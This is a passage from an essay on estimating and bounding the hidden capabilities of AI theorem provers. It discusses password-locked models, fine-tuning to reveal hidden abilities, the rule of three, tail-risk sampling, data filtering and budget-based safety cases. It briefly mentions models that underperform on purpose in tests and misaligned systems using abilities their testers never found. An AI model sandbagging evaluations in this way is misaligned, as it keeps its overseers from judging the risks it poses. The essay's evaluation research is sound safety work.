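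q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

If q is 50% and d is 90%, the failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 9%. If d is 20%, it lowers it only to 44%. Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failure is weak evidence when nobody knows d. But researchers can roughly estimate d by hiding abilities in models and trying to find them.

### Looking for abilities that researchers have hidden

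Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. In the programming experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model so that, without the password, it wrote code about as badly as Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Because they could measure how well the model did with the password, they knew how much of the ability each method had failed to recover.

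Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorize. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. Similarly, examples of searching Lean's library restored Goedel-Prover-V2's use of unrelated tools.

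The results were worse when the examples were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself, but often much worse than they did with the password. A tester could easily mistake this partial recovery for the whole ability. The problem is manageable for conversation and persuasion, because today's general models can supply excellent examples, but it would be serious for any ability in which the prover exceeded everyone who could write the examples.

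Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but doesn't need examples of good ones. It recovered most of the ability to write code and explain faults in it. It did much worse on mathematics when the model's visible behaviour imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any correct answers to reward. When they locked a model so that it normally produced random tokens, reinforcement learning couldn't get started.

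A tester also can't reward a prover for writing good replies in English if it answers every message in Lean. The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the prover on a few conversations first. In the experiments, reinforcement learning often worked faster after training on mediocre examples.

For models like these, d is close to 1 if the tester has good examples, but I expect it to be lower for provers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a very simple lock, and that their models had specifically learned to do well at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. They also locked some very small models from the start of training instead of afterwards, and these needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Long proof training might make an ability harder to bring out than any of these locks did.

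A developer could estimate d for a particular prover with a control. Before proof training, the developer would teach a copy of the starting model an invented skill, hide the skill behind a password, and then give the copy the same proof training as the original. If a separate team of testers can't find the skill in the copy, their failure to find other abilities in the real prover is only weak evidence that it lacks them. A model that deliberately underperformed in tests would also lower d, and fine-tuning on good examples only partly fixes this.

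### How much 300 failures rule out

Even with the right method, a tester can miss an ability that shows only occasionally. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial has a particular side effect. If each try succeeds with probability π, and the tries are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − π)<sup>n</sup>. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide for medical researchers, sets this chance equal to a small number α to find the upper limit π<sub>u</sub>:

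(1 − π<sub>u</sub>)<sup>n</sup> = α, so π<sub>u</sub> = 1 − α<sup>1/n</sup>

For a 95% limit, α is 0.05, and the upper limit after 300 failures is 0.99% per try. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/n for samples larger than 30, or 1% here. If the real success rate were 1%, a run of 300 failures would happen about 5% of the time.

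A 1% chance per try sounds low, but over 100 tries it gives a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). This is how the limit falls as testing continues:

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit per try | Chance of a success in 100 later tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To be confident that something won't happen in 100 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in which it doesn't happen. Running that many is practical if software can score the replies, but impractical for a persuasion trial with human participants.

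The limit also applies only to the method and tasks in the test. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 reliably gets a prover to chat and the rest never do. A tester who tries 300 randomly chosen prompts has about a 74% chance of finding none that work. The tester would be right to conclude that the average success rate is below 1%, but anyone who finds a working prompt can use it again and again.

Three hundred tries are not independent if they share a mistake. A wrong chat template could spoil all of them, in which case the tester has in effect run one bad test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no events. For a prover, that means checking whether the scoring software would have recognized a success, such as a correct answer inside a Lean comment.

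### Measuring rare successes

Rare successes can be surprisingly common across a set of questions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks to get around their safety training. They compared each model's single most likely reply with 10,000 randomly sampled ones:

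| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the replies. With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's mistakes don't explain most of the other figures, but a tester should still read the rare successes.

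These results are about refusals, so they mainly concern what the models tend to do. The same could happen with a prover's habit of writing Lean. In almost any ordinary test, a prover that replied sensibly in English once in 10,000 attempts would look unable to chat.

Sampling 10,000 replies to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from this altered model, and then correct for the alteration:

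estimate = (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> h(x<sub>i</sub>) p(x<sub>i</sub>) / q(x<sub>i</sub>)

Here k is the number of replies, and h(x<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if reply x<sub>i</sub> is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model gives that reply with probability p(x<sub>i</sub>), and the altered model with probability q(x<sub>i</sub>). For example, suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely as from the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

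A tester could try the same approach on a prover by altering it to write more English. This would be a good way to measure an ability that shows up rarely, but it wouldn't prove that an ability is absent. If the altered model also fails every time, the estimate is zero whether the prover lacks the ability or the tester chose the wrong alteration.

Another approach is to forecast from a small test to a large number of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate each prompt's own probability p<sub>i</sub> of producing the behaviour. If n users each try one prompt, the chance of at least one success is

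1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

Most of the risk tends to come from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these extremes grow in a regular way. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose the best prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 tries, and the best in 1,000 works once in 1,000. That tenfold increase in prompts cut −log Q by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the pattern holds, each further tenfold increase will cut it by another quarter, and the best prompt in 100,000 will work about 2% of the time.

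For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts from 900 samples to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the real risk. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a large error when deciding whether to release a model. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is reasonable if an operator keeps giving the prover the same sort of theorem but fails if someone studies the prover's replies and adapts.

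### What a model's design and training data rule out

Some limits on a model's capabilities can be known without testing its behaviour. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude that it can't process audio. Similarly, a prover that accepts only text can't look at a photograph. But conversation, planning, persuasion and self-knowledge all work through text, so the prover's architecture doesn't rule out any of them.

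Training data is more promising, because a model should perform poorly on a subject absent from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They also continued to perform poorly on the filtered material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

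This is much better evidence of a real limit than a failed prompt. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $100, and an attacker with $1 million could afford 10,000 times as much compute. The filtered models could also use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. None of their defences withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

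Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, expressed a similar limit in terms of computation. They filtered medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. The largest filtered model had used about 30 times that amount when they removed whole documents, and 7,000 times when they removed individual tokens.

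The 7,000-fold figure describes how inefficiently the filtered model learned medicine during pretraining. It doesn't mean that teaching the model medicine afterward would take 7,000 times the original computing budget. In a direct test, token filtering was about 10 times as robust to further training as a leading unlearning method, a useful but far smaller margin.

Milder filtering may have almost no effect. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, it roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without that reduction. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it's not surprising that a model can learn a subject from half of a very large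 dataset.

Training data can't set a low upper limit on the latent capabilities of a prover like Goedel-Prover-V2, whose starting model had already learned to chat and call functions. It might set one for the small network that Kripner and Straka trained from scratch on text about mathematics and code. A tester could search that text for dialogue, advice and argument, but would probably find some, and even small amounts can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

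Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for removing skills. A developer can find documents about viruses by searching for specific terms, but planning and persuasion have no distinctive vocabulary to search for. Mathematical writing contains many examples of both, because mathematicians plan their proofs and write explanations to convince readers.

### Limits from computing power and from looking inside

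The amount of computation used in training gives a rougher upper limit. For a small prover trained from scratch, like Kripner and Straka's, a tester could look for the best general model anyone has trained with the same amount of computation and treat its abilities as a rough upper limit on the prover's.

Barnett and Thiergart warn that better algorithms can produce dangerous abilities without any increase in computation, so a ceiling based on computation rises over time. This is less of a problem for a finished prover, because better pretraining methods won't change its existing weights. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning could still improve its performance, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. For a prover built on a large general model, computation sets no useful limit, because that model already had the abilities in question.

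In principle, the best way to show that a model lacks an ability would be to inspect the network's internal workings and find nothing that could produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools for doing this and describes a persistent gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. It lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on these tools.

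Partly understanding a network is much more useful for finding an ability than for ruling one out. A tester who finds a direction in a prover's internal activity that switches on fluent English has shown that the ability is there. If the tester finds none, the prover may lack the ability or may represent it in a way that the tool doesn't detect, and the tester has to go back to estimating d. To rule out an ability this way, researchers would need a nearly complete account of the network, and nobody has one for a model the size of a modern prover.

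### The case for a limit tied to a budget

Since nobody can rule out every possible method, developers have started to make narrower claims about what a person with a given budget could achieve. Wallace and colleagues made such a claim before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They took the role of an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

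They first used reinforcement learning to reduce the model's refusal rate to nearly 0%. They then trained it further on biology with a web browser, and on computer-security exercises with a terminal. On OpenAI's biology tests, the resulting model scored one point higher than the company's o3 model on one and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

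A claim like this is far more useful than "the model refused our requests" or "nobody can know what the model might do". Real attackers have limited money and skill, and they can choose among models. If bringing out an ability in one model takes more money or skill than getting it from another, the first model adds little risk. This argument is especially strong for misuse of provers. Anyone who wants a persuasive chatbot can download Qwen3-32B, so they have little reason to restore that ability in Goedel-Prover-V2.

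Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could, in principle, set an upper limit on a model's capabilities for misuse. Testers would only need to find everything that attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could do. This requires testers to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart consider that likely when the attackers are amateurs but not when they are governments, and they think current tests fall short.

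Poor results after fine-tuning should also reassure an operator who worries about the prover itself rather than about attackers. Nobody fine-tunes the prover to persuade its reviewers or plan office work in ordinary use, so a tester who does has tried much harder to draw out these abilities than ordinary use would.

### The case against it

The main objection is that budgets and methods change while published weights stay available. Suppose a tester finds that restoring an ability would cost ten times what any likely attacker could spend. If the cost halves every year, that margin disappears in a little over three years. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers need a large margin of safety for this reason. It is difficult to rule out that later additions, such as better scaffolding, will make even a model as weak as GPT-2 dangerous.

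People can also share the cost of retraining a model. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the retraining. OpenAI didn't include this case in its assumptions about attackers, and METR wasn't asked to consider it.

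METR's review also shows how much depends on details that outsiders can't check. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting 9, though METR counted 8. The changes were worthwhile. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of an important biology test that had overestimated performance, then reran all the models. But OpenAI didn't publish the scores that would have put gpt-oss in the "High" category. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, without revealing them. Readers who don't know those thresholds learn little from a claim that the model stays below them.

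Barnett and Thiergart think the budget is the wrong thing to measure for risks from the model's own behaviour, because a misaligned system might use abilities that its testers couldn't bring out or never thought to look for. This worry is reasonable for the most capable general models. It seems less pressing for a prover that can barely call a function without retraining, but it could become more pressing for provers built on stronger models.

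A budget-relative limit seems good enough for a prover that a company hosts. The company controls the prompts, tools and number of runs, can test well beyond those settings, and can withdraw the service if a new method appears. The limit is a much weaker basis for publishing weights, because nobody can recall them. It then becomes a forecast about other people's skill and spending, and should come with a wide margin.

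### A draft claim for a prover

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows one way to write such a claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. In the template, which covers cyberattacks, the developer starts with a broad claim about risk, names specific attackers and targets, chooses tasks that stand in for the attack, and reports how the model did on them. At each step the developer also lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

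Here is what a similar claim might look like for an imaginary prover, with invented numbers:

> The testers could not get this prover to complete any of 100 office tasks on a computer, drawn at random from a larger collection, each of which takes a trained person about an hour. Before the test, they fine-tuned the prover on 10,000 examples of similar work, tried 200 prompts and two agent frameworks on practice tasks, and used 5,000 GPU-hours. They then made 30 attempts at each task. With 95% confidence, the resulting system would complete fewer than 3% of the tasks in the collection within 30 attempts. The same methods recovered at least 90% of the performance that another team had hidden in a copy of the prover. The claim does not cover larger budgets, further pretraining, or systems that combine the prover with a general model. It expires after 12 months, or sooner if anyone gets a comparable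 prover to complete such tasks.

The prover failed all 3,000 attempts, 30 at each of 100 tasks. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent failures would give an upper limit of 0.1%, but repeated attempts at one task provide little information about other tasks. The limit is therefore 3%, which counts each task as a single failure. It also applies only to 30 attempts per task. If the prover could complete a task once in 1,000 attempts, it would still almost certainly fail all 30.

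The hidden ability in the copy is meant to give a rough estimate of d. The check would be fairer if the ability resembled office work and the copy went through the full proof training after the other team hid the ability. Without this check, a reader couldn't tell whether the prover lacked an ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers match their effort to the attacker's capability. For the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding until the remaining failures look genuine and further work brings little gain. Goemans and colleagues also warn that a developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. An outside group should therefore choose the tasks, or at least review them.

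They recommend starting with the easiest tasks that could cause harm, reasoning that a model that fails these is unlikely to manage harder ones. This would add a margin of safety with little effort, but evaluators need to be careful when applying it to provers, because tasks that look easy to people aren't always easy for the model, as Olejniczak and colleagues found with equivalent theorems. A mix of short tasks from different kinds of work would be safer than a single series ordered from easy to hard.

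A developer couldn't honestly make even a modest claim of this kind about Goedel-Prover-V2's function calling, because 100 examples restored most of the skill, and any budget worth considering would allow for that many.
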